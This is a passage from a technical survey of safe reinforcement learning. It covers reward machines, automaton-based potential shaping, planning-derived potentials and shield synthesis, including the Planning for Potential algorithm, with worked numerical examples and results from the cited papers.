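Reward machines, which give different rewards after different histories, usually describe the task itself. Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues proposed computing potentials for them automatically. Their method treats the machine as a small MDP in which the agent can choose any move between memory states. It uses the best return from each memory state as that state's potential, and finds these returns with value iteration, which repeatedly updates each state's value from the values of its successors.

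Goodall and Belardinelli use a lower discount factor for this calculation than for the agent, which gives the agent an immediate reward for progress. In the gate example, a discount factor of 0.5 gives the potentials in the table above. With the agent's factor of 0.95, "waiting" would have a potential of 0.95, and opening the gate would give a shaping reward of 0.95 × 1 − 0.95 = 0.

A reward machine also lets the agent learn more from each step. A step's labels do not depend on the machine's memory, so a program can work out what would have happened from every other memory state. With 22 memory states, one step provides up to 22 training examples. The extra examples are called counterfactual experiences.

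### Automaton constraints with learned penalties

*Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Quint, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses automata to define the costs in a CMDP. The designer writes the forbidden patterns, such as moving left, right, left and right in consecutive steps. Training subtracts the cost of each violation from the reward, weighted by either a fixed coefficient or a Lagrange multiplier. The agent observes the automaton's memory state.

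To warn the agent earlier, the researchers add β(γΦ(q') − Φ(q)) to the cost, where β sets the strength of the warning and

Φ(q) = (1/2)^(T(q)/B)

T(q) is the average number of steps from q to the next violation, which the program estimates from the agent's own episodes. B is the length of an episode divided by the cost limit. For episodes of 1,000 steps and a limit of 25, B is 40. The potential is then 0.25 when the next violation is 80 steps away on average, 0.5 when it is 40 steps away, and 1 at the violation itself. With γ = 0.99 and β = 1, moving from a potential of 0.25 to 0.5 adds 0.245 to the cost, and moving back subtracts 0.2525. Unlike a count of automaton moves, T(q) measures time in the environment, but it also depends on the agent's current behavior. The program therefore updates T(q) only between episodes, so that the potential stays fixed within each one.

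Quint and colleagues tested the approach on 12 simulated navigation tasks. They avoided the problem of the two-state automaton by dividing the distance to the nearest hazard into ten levels. Compared with a standard Lagrangian agent, an agent that also observed the memory state had a lower cost over all of training on 11 tasks, a higher return on seven, and fewer violations at the end of training on nine.

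These gains came from showing the agent the memory state, without the shaped cost. The shaped cost improved the return at a given level of cost only when the penalty weight was small. Across eight combinations of game and rule in three Atari games, the settings with the fewest violations included the shaped cost in only three of the eight.

On HalfCheetah, a ban on jittery joint movements even helped the agent with its task. A penalty weight of 10 raised the return from 1,555 to 2,524 and reduced violations per episode from 83 to 62. A weight of 1,000 reduced violations to 17, but the return fell to 639.

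### Safeguards that issue rewards

*Progressive Safeguards for Safe and Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Omi, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2024) computes the reward with a "safeguard", an automaton that tracks whether a run has broken the safety rule. It gives the agent the task reward until the rule is broken and a fixed penalty from then on.

Because the penalty replaces the task reward, an agent that violates a rule also loses everything it would have earned later. In the two-route example, the short route enters the hazard before it reaches the goal, so an agent that takes it never receives the reward of 1. Any penalty, however small, then makes the safe route best.

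According to one theorem, any penalty below the task reward makes the best policy as safe as possible. The proof assumes that the task reward is the same at every step and that an unsafe run receives the penalty from its first step. Without these assumptions, the theorem can fail. Suppose an agent can take a safe route or a short route that enters a hazard only 5% of the time. If entering the hazard brings a penalty of 0.1 at every later step forever, the short route still returns about 0.720, compared with 0.698 for the safe route. The agent therefore takes the short route, although the penalty is below every task reward. In this example, the penalty must be more than about 0.122 per step for the safe route to return more.

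The method also uses a curriculum of rules. In a grid based on Minecraft, the first safeguards forbid any contact with lava or a monster. A later one permits contact with lava after the agent has taken wood to a workbench, where it can build a bridge. When the automaton enters a new memory state, the agent starts from the values it learned in earlier memory states, so it does not have to relearn that lava is dangerous.

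In that grid and in a first-person shooting game, over ten runs each, the agent earned a similar return to an agent without safeguards and committed far fewer violations. Training on the final rule alone led to more violations and, in the grid, a lower return. In the shooting game, Omi and colleagues found that larger penalties reduced violations during training, although the finished policies earned the same return. This agrees with the calculations for fixed penalties above the threshold.

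### Hierarchical potential-based shaping

Real tasks often have several requirements of unequal importance. Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications*, sort them into three classes:

- safety: a condition that must always hold, such as not touching the walls of a race track;
- target: the single goal of the task, such as completing a lap;
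- comfort: conditions that should hold as often as possible, such as steering gently.

Safety takes priority over the target, and the target over comfort. Each requirement has the form f(s) ≥ 0 and receives a score between 0 and 1. A safety requirement scores 1 if it holds and 0 if it does not. Target and comfort requirements score 1 if they hold, and otherwise

1 − f(s)/l

where l is the lowest value that f can take. The score therefore falls steadily to 0 as the violation gets worse.

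The potential is a weighted sum of all the scores. The weight of each requirement is the product of the scores of all the requirements in more important classes:

- a safety requirement has weight 1;
- the target's weight is the product of all the safety scores;
- a comfort requirement's weight is that product times the target score.

Suppose that a car has completed half a lap without touching a wall, so its safety score is 1 and its target score is 0.5. It is keeping to the centre of the track, which scores 1, but steering rather sharply, which scores 0.6. The potential is

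1 + 1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 × (1 + 0.6) = 2.3

If the car touches a wall, the safety score and every other weight become zero, so the potential drops to 0. Comfort matters more as the car nears the end of the lap, so the car cannot earn much reward by driving smoothly without making progress.

The base reward is 1 for reaching the target and 0 otherwise, and a safety violation ends the episode. The shaping reward is Ψ(s') − Ψ(s), where Ψ is the potential. The researchers state that it preserves the best policy when there is no discounting, but that result requires the potential to be zero at the end of an episode, and the formula does not set it to zero. In the example, the final potential is 0 if the car crashes and 2.3 if it stops safely until time runs out. The base reward is 0 in both cases, so the shaped return is 2.3 higher for the safe stop. A designer may want that, but it changes the ranking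 of policies, which would not happen if the final potential were always zero.

The training settings list a discount factor of γ = 0.99, but the shaping reward omits γ. As a result, the agent receives an extra 0.01 times the new state's potential at each step, compared with ordinary potential-based shaping. This directly rewards the agent for staying in safe and comfortable states.

Berducci and colleagues compared this reward with several others on five simulated tasks. The table gives the percentage of test episodes in which the agent reached the target without a safety violation. The "whole formula" method scores the complete specification once per episode, and the "weighted sum" method gives each requirement a fixed weight, with the highest for safety.

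| Task | Expert's reward | Whole formula | Weighted sum | Hierarchical |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driving alone | 74% | 32% | 75% | 73% |
| Following a car | 97% | 12% | 81% | 99% |
| Moon landing | 72% | 0% | 91% | 91% |
| Two-legged walking | 99% | 45% | 43% | 96% |
| Walking over obstacles | 29% | 0% | 3% | 85% |

The hierarchical reward was the only one that did well on every task, and the researchers also ran driving policies trained with it on small real race cars. The agents still broke a safety requirement in 3% of episodes when driving alone and in 15% when walking over obstacles.

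### Moving safety out of the reward

Berducci and Grosu (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, removed the safety requirements from the potential and made each one a separate cost with its own limit. This leaves only the target and comfort scores in the potential. The shaping reward is now γΨ(s') − Ψ(s), the usual form with discounting.

The limits determine which policies are acceptable, and shaping helps the agent find a good one among them. Because a violation has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, the expected cost is the probability of failure, with later failures discounted more.

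To keep the agent safe while it learns, the algorithm checks each new policy before using it. It estimates the new policy's costs from episodes recorded with the old policy, giving more weight to episodes that the new policy would make more likely. It accepts the new policy only if a statistical upper bound on each cost is no higher than a threshold, which is normally the old policy's estimated cost.

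Berducci and Grosu tested this check on a simulated cart that balances a pole. With a learning rate ten times larger than a suitable value, the cost of an ordinary algorithm fluctuated severely, while the cost with the check fell steadily. At the suitable rate, the check slowed learning. They tested the shaping reward separately, so their experiments do not show how well the two parts work together.

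### Automaton Constrained Q-Learning

*Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) also separates safety from progress, but extracts both from a single automaton. For each memory state, a program sorts the outgoing moves into two groups. The agent must avoid triggering any move to a state from which the automaton can never reach acceptance. The remaining moves give the next subgoals. In the gate example, the "waiting" state has the safety condition "do not drive while the gate is closed" and the subgoal "open the gate". The "opened" state has the subgoal "get outside" and no safety condition.

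The method, ACQL, does not use potentials to reward progress. The agent receives a reward of 1 only in an accepting state. Because it also observes its current subgoals, it can learn through hindsight experience replay, which relabels a failed attempt as if the place the agent reached had been its goal. An agent that misses the button by a metre still learns how to reach the spot where it ended up.

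The agent learns a second function that estimates the lowest safety margin it will have from now on. The margin is positive when the safety condition holds and negative when it is violated. If the future margins are 0.4, 0.2, −0.1 and 0.3, the lowest is −0.1, so the run contains a violation. The agent picks the action with the highest Q-value among those whose estimated lowest margin is above zero. This method doesn't require choosing a penalty or a limit on total cost.

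The method provably converges to the right values when the numbers of states and actions are finite. If outcomes are uncertain, however, the constraint applies to the average of the lowest margin. An action with a lowest margin of 0.5 in 90% of cases and −1 in the other 10% averages 0.35, so the agent may take it despite a 10% chance of a violation.

Manganaris and colleagues tested ACQL with three simulated robots on five tasks each. They compared it with a reward machine that has automatic shaping and counterfactual experiences, and with the Logical Options Framework, which learns a separate policy for each subgoal and subtracts 1,000 for every unsafe step. The table gives the range of success rates across robots and tasks.

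| Method | Tasks without a safety rule | Tasks with a safety rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ACQL | 84–100% | 60–100% |
| Logical Options Framework | 76–100% | 0–15% |
| Shaped reward machine | 0–61% | 0–4% |

The reward machine mostly failed even without a safety rule, so its results are better evidence about the difficulty of reaching distant goals than about safety. The Logical Options Framework is a more informative comparison because it usually reached the goals but entered forbidden regions despite a large penalty.

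ACQL needed both hindsight replay and the lowest margin. Without hindsight replay, the average success rate fell from 91.5% to 12.9%, excluding a task that repeats forever. When the researchers replaced the lowest margin with an ordinary sum of costs, success on the tasks with safety rules fell from 75.4% to 4.6%. They also trained a policy for a robot arm to visit three places in a cabinet without touching the walls. The policy succeeded in all 16 simulated trials, and they then ran it on a real arm.

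### Shaping the cost of a safety rule

Goodall and Belardinelli tested automaton potentials on a pure safety rule. In their 15-by-15 grid, coloured squares pay a reward of 1, and a random move replaces the agent's choice 10% of the time. An agent that enters a bomb square must stay there for one more step. (They give the automaton for this rule 22 memory states in one appendix and four in another, so its exact size is unclear.)

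They shaped the cost of two agents. The first was a version of RECREG, which trains one policy for the task and a backup policy that tries to make violations as unlikely as possible. Only the backup policy received the shaped cost. The second agent, QL-λ, was an ordinary Q-learner with a fixed penalty weight. For both, the shaped cost was

C + γv(q') − v(q)

where C is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and v(q) is the potential of memory state q. The researchers calculated the potentials in two ways:

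- automatic shaping used value iteration on the automaton, which gives higher values to memory states closer to a violation;
- cycle-based shaping used the number of moves on the shortest path back to the automaton's initial state, with an infinite value for violations.

Cycle-based shaping adapts an idea from cycle experience replay, a method for general linear temporal logic (LTL) rules. It subtracts reward when the agent moves away from the initial memory state and adds it back when the agent returns.

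With automatic shaping, RECREG became slightly unstable during learning and settled on a worse policy, while QL-λ collapsed completely to the safest possible behaviour, which earned no reward. Cycle-based shaping made RECREG's learning more stable and led to the best policy. It also improved both safety and return for QL-λ. These results come from learning curves for one rule in one grid. In the same experiment, both agents learned slowly without counterfactual experiences.

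The invariance theorem does not guarantee that an agent will find the best policy, so the collapse of QL-λ does not contradict it. QL-λ multiplies the shaped cost by its penalty weight, which the researchers list as 10 for this grid. A rise of 0.5 in the potential therefore becomes a penalty of about 5, while a coloured square gives a reward of only 1. An agent that receives such large penalties early in training may learn to avoid the coloured squares before it discovers that later refunds cancel the penalties. The researchers attribute the collapse to the sensitivity of the balance between penalty and reward, which is consistent with this explanation.

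The theorem may not apply to RECREG's backup policy. The paper describes an objective in which a violation counts equally whenever it happens, so costs before a violation are not discounted. But the shaping formula still contains γ, so the potentials no longer cancel. With γ = 0.99, shaping lowers the cost by 0.005 at every step an agent stays in a memory state with a potential of 0.5. Over an episode of 250 steps, this adds up to 1.25, which is more than the cost of a violation.

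Cycle-based shaping also falls outside the theorem, in its case because the potential is infinite in a violated state. The automaton can never leave that state, so the formula in effect adds an unlimited penalty for breaking the rule, which no later shaping reward cancels. This penalty may have contributed as much to the better results as the guidance from the potentials did, but the experiment did not test the two separately.

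## Rewards computed by planning in a simplified model

Potentials based only on a rule's automaton leave out the layout of the environment, such as how far the car is from the button. A designer who has a rough model of the environment can calculate more informative potentials by planning in it. The usual recipe has four steps:

1. Describe the task coarsely, leaving out details such as steering.
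2. Run a planner on the coarse version before training starts.
3. Turn the solution into a potential for each coarse situation, or abstract state.
4. During training, look up the abstract states before and after each real step, and add γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward.

The designer has to supply the facts that describe an abstract state, the effects of each abstract action, a goal, and a map from real states to abstract states. Many planners accept this information in STRIPS, a notation from the early 1970s. It lists the facts that an action requires, the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false:

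| Action | Requires | Makes true | Makes false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Press button | car inside, gate closed | gate open | gate closed |
| Drive out | car inside, gate open | car outside | car inside |

If the car starts inside with the gate closed, the planner finds the plan "press button, drive out".

The extra reward is a difference of potentials, so it does not change which policy is best, even when that policy is unsafe. Most experiments with rewards computed by planning had no safety constraint and tested only whether agents learned faster.

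### An example with four rooms

Four rooms, A, B, C and D, form a square. Doors connect A to B, A to C, B to D and C to D. The agent starts in A, and entering D gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. In the abstract model, each action takes the agent through one door, and the discount factor is 0.8 per door. Working backwards from the goal, the planner gives B and C a value of 1 and A a value of 0.8. The value of D is 0 because the task is over.

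With these values as potentials and γ = 0.95 for the real agent, the extra rewards are:

- from A to B or C: 0.95 × 1 − 0.8 = 0.15
- from B or C back to A: 0.95 × 0.8 − 1 = −0.24
- from B or C to D: 0 − 1 = −1, which cancels the task reward of 1

The agent receives a positive reward at the first door, long before it finds the goal. Inside a room it gets no guidance, because every step there gives the same small negative reward.

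Now suppose a rule forbids room B. If the designer deletes B from the model and sets its potential to 0, the agent earns −0.8 for entering B and still earns 0.15 for entering C. This steers the agent towards C early in training but does not change which route is best. The designer still needs a penalty or a shield to enforce the rule, which is why the Planning for Potential algorithm combines a shield with potentials planned in a safety game.

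### Following a single plan

Early work used a single STRIPS plan. Grounds and Kudenko (2008), in *Combining Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Planning*, connected a planner to a Q-learning agent and reported that the combination coped much better with larger tasks. Grześ and Kudenko (2008), in *Plan-based Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning*, also used STRIPS knowledge to shape the reward. The basic idea is to reward the agent's position along the plan:

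Φ(s) = ω × (position in the plan of the abstract state that contains s)

The constant ω sets the size of the rewards. In the four-room example, a planner might return the route A, B, D. With ω = 0.5, A has a potential of 0.5 and B has a potential of 1. D has a potential of 0 because the episode ends there. If C also gets 0 because it is not in the plan, the rewards differ from those of the value function:

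| Move | Value function | Single plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A to B | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| A to C | 0.15 | −0.5 |
| C back to A | −0.24 | 0.475 |
| C to D, including the task reward | 0 | 1 |

The plan's potentials discourage the agent from entering C and reward it for going back to A, although the goal is next to C. A single plan gives useful guidance only along its own route, while a value function gives it from every room. The designer can instead let the agent keep its last potential while it is off the plan. The penalty for moving from A to C is then only 0.025, the same as for a step inside A. But the potential then depends on the agent's history, so the agent should also observe the last plan position it reached.

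Finding a single plan takes less computation than value iteration. An abstract model with 20 true-or-false facts can have more than a million states. Value iteration calculates a value for each of them, while a planner can stop once it finds one route, which may be only 20 actions long. Wider guidance also doesn't guarantee better results. In their 2008 experiments, Grześ and Kudenko found that plan-based shaping did better than the basic form of shaping with an abstract MDP.

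A partial-order plan fixes the order of two actions only where it matters. In *Leveraging Symbolic Planning Models in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Illanes, Yan and colleagues (2019) give the example of a robot that brings coffee and mail to an office. It must collect each item before delivering it, but it can collect either one first, and the better order depends on where it starts. The researchers turn the plan into a reward machine that gives a reward of 1 when the whole plan is complete. At each point, the agent can choose only pre-trained skills that advance the plan. They report that their agents reached good policies on new tasks in very few training steps.

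Plans can also guide several agents at once. *Plan-based reward shaping for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2016) reports that both joint and individual plans can significantly improve learning. *Overcoming incorrect knowledge in plan-based reward shaping* (Efthymiadis, Devlin and Kudenko) points out that a wrong plan slows learning.

For a robot with continuous movements, a plan can be a list of L points that lead to the goal. Schubert, Oguz and Toussaint (2021), in *Plan-Based Relaxed Reward Shaping for Goal-Directed Tasks*, pay the robot 1 in the goal region and elsewhere pay

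(1 − Δ) × (k + 1)/L × g(distance to point k)

Here k is the index of the nearest point, counting from 0, and g falls from 1 as the distance to it grows. The small constant Δ keeps the reward below 1 outside the goal region. With five points and Δ = 0.1, the robot earns 0.54 per step at the third point and 0.27 where that point is still the nearest but g is one half. This reward is not a difference of potentials, so it can change which route is best. A plan that avoids a hazard might therefore make the safer route more attractive, but the guarantee covers only the region where the robot ends up, not the route it takes.

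### Values from an abstract MDP

Burden and Kudenko (2020), in *Uniform State Abstraction For Reinforcement Learning*, give the general formula for potentials from an abstract MDP:

Φ(s) = ω × V(Z(s))

Z maps a real state to its abstract state, and V is the value the planner calculates for that abstract state. Burden and Kudenko describe two earlier methods in which experts wrote the whole abstract MDP by hand. A third method needed only the map Z and a set of multi-step actions, but its test on the board game Othello still relied on knowledge of which positions are desirable, such as corners and edges. Their own method builds the model from exploration.

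The designer also has to choose how coarse the model should be. Suppose an agent crosses a 100-by-100 grid from one corner to the opposite one. If the model divides the grid into four large squares, the agent crosses two boundaries on a direct route. With 100 smaller squares it crosses 18, so it gets feedback much more often. But planning in finer models soon takes a lot of computation. A robot described by six variables, each divided into ten ranges, has a million abstract states.

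An abstract model can also mislead the agent if similar abstract moves take different amounts of actual time. If room B takes 5 steps to cross and room C takes 50, the four-room model still gives them the same value. Burden and Kudenko acknowledge this weakness but report that it did not seem to cause much trouble in their experiments.

### Several levels of abstraction

In *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*, Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023) use several models of the same task and solve them from coarsest to finest. For a robot, the first model could have a state for each room, the second a state for each grid square, and the third could represent the robot's exact position, direction and speed. The values learned in each model become the potentials for the next. The designer has to map the states of each model to the next coarser one, but doesn't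 have to match their actions.

Cipollone and colleagues deliberately depart from Grześ's rule that the potential must be zero wherever an episode ends, and keep the usual potential when time runs out. In the four-room example, Grześ's rule gives every failed episode a return of −0.8, whether the agent ends in B or never leaves A. With the usual potential and a limit of 20 steps, a failed episode returns −0.442 if it ends in B and −0.513 if it ends in A, so the agent receives a higher return for getting closer.

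Because this can change the best policy, the method trains two learners on the same experience. The first receives the shaped reward and chooses the actions. The second receives only the task reward, and its policy is the final result. Cipollone and colleagues prove that the second learner converges to the best policy for the task if the algorithm can learn from another policy's actions and the first learner keeps trying every action. A good safety record during training is therefore weak evidence that the final policy is safe, because that policy did not choose the actions.

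They also prove a limit on how much task return the first learner's best policy can lose:

2N(ε + γν)/(1 − γ)²

N is the number of abstract states. ε measures how differently this policy and the best task policy move between abstract states, and ν measures how much the value of entering an abstract state depends on where the agent enters it. ν is zero if only one door connects each pair of neighbouring rooms. But with eight rooms, γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.01, the limit is still 64. No policy can lose more than 1 in a task that gives a reward of 1 at the goal, so the limit is uninformative here.

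The experiments give better evidence. In a four-room grid, ordinary Q-learning and the new method both learned the task fairly easily. In an eight-room grid, Q-learning did not learn it in a reasonable time, while the new method reliably found the best policy over ten runs. The new method was also faster than Delayed Q-learning, which has a proven limit on its learning time, even counting the steps spent on the coarse model. Keeping the potential at the end of failed episodes worked noticeably better than setting it to zero. None of these navigation tasks had a safety constraint.

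### Search distances and planning heuristics

If a search program can solve the task itself, the potential Φ(s) can be −d(s), where d(s) is the length of the remaining solution from state s. Yang, Preuss and Plaat (2021), in *Potential-based Reward Shaping in Sokoban*, tested this on the puzzle game, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They calculated d(s) with A*, a standard search algorithm.

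The researchers trained agents on 100 puzzles with one box, 100 with two and 60 with three, and averaged the results over five runs. On the one-box puzzles, agents without shaping succeeded within 60,000 steps, and shaping made learning about four times faster. On the harder puzzles, agents with shaping succeeded within 50,000 steps, while agents without it solved about 20% of the puzzles.

Some mistakes in Sokoban are irreversible, such as pushing a box into a corner. When a move makes the puzzle unsolvable, Yang and colleagues give the agent a reward of −d(s) − 1 and then stop the shaping. The agent can't earn this loss back, so it acts as a penalty. In a puzzle with a 12-move solution, getting stuck on the first move gives a shaping reward of −13, while wandering back to the start gives a total of zero. The penalty is similar to a safety rule, but the researchers report how many puzzles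 the agents solved, not how often they got stuck.

The shaping formula also omits γ, although the agent uses γ = 0.99. At a distance of 12, this lowers the reward by 0.12 per step compared with the usual form, which is more than the task's own penalty of 0.1 per step. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that A* cannot solve harder puzzles in a reasonable time. The agents therefore practised only on puzzles that a program could already solve. The benefit of training them was a single neural network that can play from the screen image without searching.

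Classical planners guide their search with heuristics, quick estimates of the distance to the goal. A common kind of heuristic is computed by solving an easier version of the problem in which facts, once true, stay true. Gehring, Asai and colleagues (2021) turn two heuristics of this kind into potentials for reward shaping in *Reinforcement Learning for Classical Planning*.

Their tasks have a reward of −1 per step, so the obvious potential is Φ(s) = −h(s), where h is the estimated number of steps to the goal. This potential can make standing still look attractive early in training, because h counts every step equally while the agent discounts later steps. With γ = 0.95 and a perfect estimate of 40 steps, the best possible return is −17.4, but the potential is −40. An agent that stands still then earns −1 + 0.95 × (−40) + 40 = 1 per step, although in the long run standing still is no better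 than without shaping.

Gehring and colleagues correct this by discounting the estimate:

h_γ(s) = (1 − γʰ⁽ˢ⁾)/(1 − γ)

For 40 steps, this gives 17.4. With Φ(s) = −h_γ(s) and a perfect estimate, every step along the shortest route earns exactly 0, and standing still at a distance of 40 earns −0.13. The correction also keeps potentials finite at dead ends, where h can be infinite; with γ = 0.95, h_γ is never more than 20.

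The researchers trained agents on eight kinds of planning problem, with 20 runs each. The table gives the average number of times an agent reached a goal during training on four of them. The two heuristics are h_add and h_FF.

| Problem | No shaping | h_add | h_FF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stacking blocks | 362 | 527 | 621 |
| Delivering packages | 93 | 502 | 488 |
| Parking cars | 400 | 809 | 814 |
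| Visiting every location | 211 | 198 | 350 |

They then used the learned values to guide a search on new problems. On 250 block-stacking problems, the search solved 126 with h_add alone, 187 on average after training with h_add, and 73 after training without shaping. The training problems had 2 to 6 blocks, while the test problems had 10 to 50. On package delivery, however, the search solved 243 of 250 problems with h_FF alone but only 80 after training. The study did not test safety.

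Potentials can also come from sources other than a planner. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gets its potentials with the help of a model trained on images and text, and keeps improving them during training.

### Symbolic deep reinforcement learning

Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *SDRL*, use a planner to decide which skills an agent should practise. The planner has no fixed goal such as reaching room D. It looks for a plan with a higher quality than the previous one, where the quality is the sum of the estimated rewards ρ(s, a) for attempting each subtask a in situation s. The researchers call this the intrinsic goal. Training repeats these steps:

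1. The planner proposes a sequence of subtasks with a higher estimated quality. Untried subtasks start with very high estimates, so the planner includes them early.
2. A separate neural network practises each subtask and receives an intrinsic reward for completing it.
3. If a subtask succeeds in at least 90% of its last 100 attempts, the program updates its estimate with the task reward it earns. Otherwise, it uses a fixed negative number.
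4. The new estimates set the quality that the next plan must beat.

Lyu and colleagues tested the method on the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, where collecting a key earns a reward of 100 and then opening a door earns 300. They described the room with six locations and 13 subtasks, and wrote software to recognise objects on the screen. Over ten runs, the agent learned to collect the full 400 after about 1.5 million steps. Hierarchical deep Q-learning, an earlier method without a symbolic planner, did not do so reliably even after 2.5 million steps.

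In a taxi simulation, the reward for delivering a passenger fell from 50 to 5 over ten tasks, while a coupon on the map always paid 10. From the eighth task on, the best policy was to collect the coupon and ignore the passenger. The SDRL agent switched to this policy, but an earlier system with a fixed goal of delivering the passenger did not.

This flexibility is a drawback if the fixed goal is a safety requirement, because the planner drops any subtask that doesn't earn enough reward. A designer could prevent this by declaring unsafe subtasks impossible in the planner's rules, but the network carrying out a permitted subtask could still do something unsafe. Lyu and colleagues did not test a safety constraint.

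### Rewards from verified hybrid-systems models

Qian and Mitsch (2023) address safety in *Reward Shaping from Hybrid Systems Models in Reinforcement Learning*. A hybrid system combines separate control decisions, such as when to brake, with continuous motion. The researchers start from a train control model that describes which accelerations keep a vehicle within its speed limits. A tool called ModelPlex turns such a model into a monitor, a formula that checks whether the model allows each chosen action.

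The monitor looks ahead. Let v be the current speed, d the next speed limit, A and B the maximum acceleration and braking, and ε the time between decisions. The vehicle must brake fully once its distance to the next limit is no more than

(v² − d²)/(2B) + (A/B + 1)(Aε²/2 + vε)

The first term is the braking distance, and the second allows for the delay before the next decision. In the experiment, A and B are 3 m/s² and ε is 0.1 seconds. A car travelling at 80 km/h towards a 40 km/h limit must therefore start braking about 66 metres before the sign.

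To get a reward from the monitor, Qian and Mitsch measure each condition's margin, which is how far it is from being violated. If several conditions must hold together, they use the smallest margin, and if any one of several is enough, they use the largest. The result is positive for allowed actions and negative for violations. The main version of the reward ignores positive margins, so that the car isn't rewarded for driving too slowly, and adds a penalty when the margin is negative. Because the margins mix metres with units of speed and acceleration, the designer may have to rescale them. One rescaled version cubes the margin when the car exceeds the limit by more than 1 m/s.

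The researchers trained simulated cars on a road with speed limits of 50, 80, 40 and 50 km/h. They compared the new rewards with a hand-written reward that already had a speeding penalty. Training settled after about 1,250 rounds with the main version of the new rewards, compared with 3,000 for the hand-written reward. However, the agents used different learning rates, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward.

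Some agents trained with the main version stayed below every speed limit, but others drove too fast when the next limit was lower. In a second set of tests, the researchers changed the rule so that the car only had to meet each limit by the end of its zone. A car could then enter the 40 km/h zone at 80 km/h without breaking the rule, as long as it didn't accelerate. Agents trained with the main version satisfied this weaker rule, but agents trained with the rescaled margins violated it.

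Another version used the margin as a potential, and its agents also satisfied the weaker rule. By the invariance theorem, a potential cannot serve as a speeding penalty, so the other rewards or the details of training may explain that result. Qian and Mitsch conclude that the generated rewards generally preserved the hand-written reward's level of safety. The proof about the train control model does not apply to an agent that only receives rewards based on that model, and they suggest adding a shield to deal with the remaining violations.

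## Combining a safety filter with planned rewards: the Planning for Potential algorithm

A shield can prevent the violations that remain after an agent has trained on rewards alone, but it can also make the task much harder to learn. *Planning for potential* (den Hengst, François-Lavet and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem by adding potential-based shaping to a shield. Its algorithm, Planning for Potential (P4P), uses one simplified model of the environment to calculate both which actions the shield should block and how far the agent is from its goal if it obeys the rules.

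### Why a shield can slow down learning

The researchers start from a simple theorem: as in a CMDP, the best safe policy never earns more than the best unrestricted policy.

Earlier work on shields mostly dealt with tasks in which danger also lowers the agent's reward. In such tasks, a shield makes learning easier. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, an agent receives 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for slipping into lava. With a shield, it earned high rewards early in training. In another task, where an adversary tries to catch the agent, the agent never learned to avoid the adversary without a shield, and its reward stayed low.

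Rules in health care and finance often have the opposite effect. Den Hengst and colleagues point out that regulators tend to forbid behaviour that earns high rewards but occasionally does serious harm. To predict whether a rule will hinder the agent, they compare the shortest path to the goal with and without the rule. They expect safe policies to earn as much reward as unsafe ones if the two paths have the same length. If the rule lengthens the path, the best possible return falls and the agent has to discover a longer sequence of actions.

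The two-route example is one such case. A shield removes the short route and leaves the agent with the safe one, which is much harder to find by chance. Shaping can shorten the search for the safe route, though it cannot restore the return lost by removing the short one.

### The abstraction and the safety game

P4P needs a written rule, a goal, an abstract transition model and two labelling functions, one for states and one for actions. In the parking example, the state facts are "gate open" and "car inside", and the action facts are "drive" and "press button".

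The abstract transition model is an automaton with these parts:

- a set of model states, including an initial one;
- a transition function δ, which gives the next model state from the current one, the facts about the environment's state and the facts about the agent's action;
- a set F of valid model states.

The model is an abstraction of the MDP if every sequence of states and actions with non-zero probability keeps it inside F. It must therefore allow every sequence that can happen, but it may also allow some that never do. It contains no probabilities or task rewards. If a real step takes the model outside F, the model was not an abstraction. A program can detect this during a run and hand control to a person or a fallback policy.

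P4P runs the model and the rule's automaton side by side. Each state g of a safety game pairs a model state with a memory state. On every turn, the environment chooses the facts about its state, and then the agent chooses an action. The agent loses if the rule's automaton ever reaches "violated". Because the environment is an opponent in this game, the agent needs a strategy that works against everything the model allows, including unlikely events.

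### Computing the shield

Roderick Bloem and colleagues introduced shield synthesis, the automatic construction of a shield from a rule and a model, in 2015. Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues applied it to reinforcement learning in 2018, and P4P uses their version. A standard way to solve a safety game works backwards from the violations:

1. Mark every game state that contains "violated" as losing.
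2. Mark any other state as losing if the environment can choose facts that leave the agent only with actions leading to losing states.
3. Repeat step 2 until it marks no new states.

The shield permits an action only if it leads to an unmarked state. If the initial state is unmarked, the agent always has at least one permitted action. The agent then never breaks the rule, provided that the model is an abstraction.

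Step 2 matters when the agent can get trapped before it violates anything. Suppose the car can roll onto a ramp in front of the gate, where it can't reach the button and can only drive forward. Rolling onto the ramp doesn't break the rule against driving before the gate opens, but the car's next action will break it if the gate stays closed. The program marks "on the ramp with the gate closed" as losing, so the shield stops the car from rolling there until the gate has opened. Because the model has no probabilities, the shield does this even if the gate nearly always opens by itself within a second.

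Some newer shields use probabilities. The software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* calculates the risk of every state-action pair and lets the designer choose an acceptable level, such as 0.01 or 0.001. A P4P shield allows no risk, but the designer does not have to estimate probabilities.

### From distances to potentials

The designer also writes a symbolic goal, which is a set of facts that should hold together in some step. For the car, this is "outside". For each safe game state g, the program finds Δ(g), the number of moves in the shortest play that reaches the goal without leaving the shield's permitted actions. The potential is

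Φ(g) = c × (Δ(g₀) − Δ(g))

where g₀ is the initial game state and c is a positive constant. The potential is zero at the start and rises by c with each move towards the goal.

Δ is calculated as if the environment will behave as favorably as possible, whereas the shield allows for the worst case. For example, the shortest play may depend on the gate opening at the first press of the button. Den Hengst and colleagues acknowledge that these distances can be too optimistic. If the shortest play is unlikely, they expect the shaping to have little effect because the agent will rarely experience that play.

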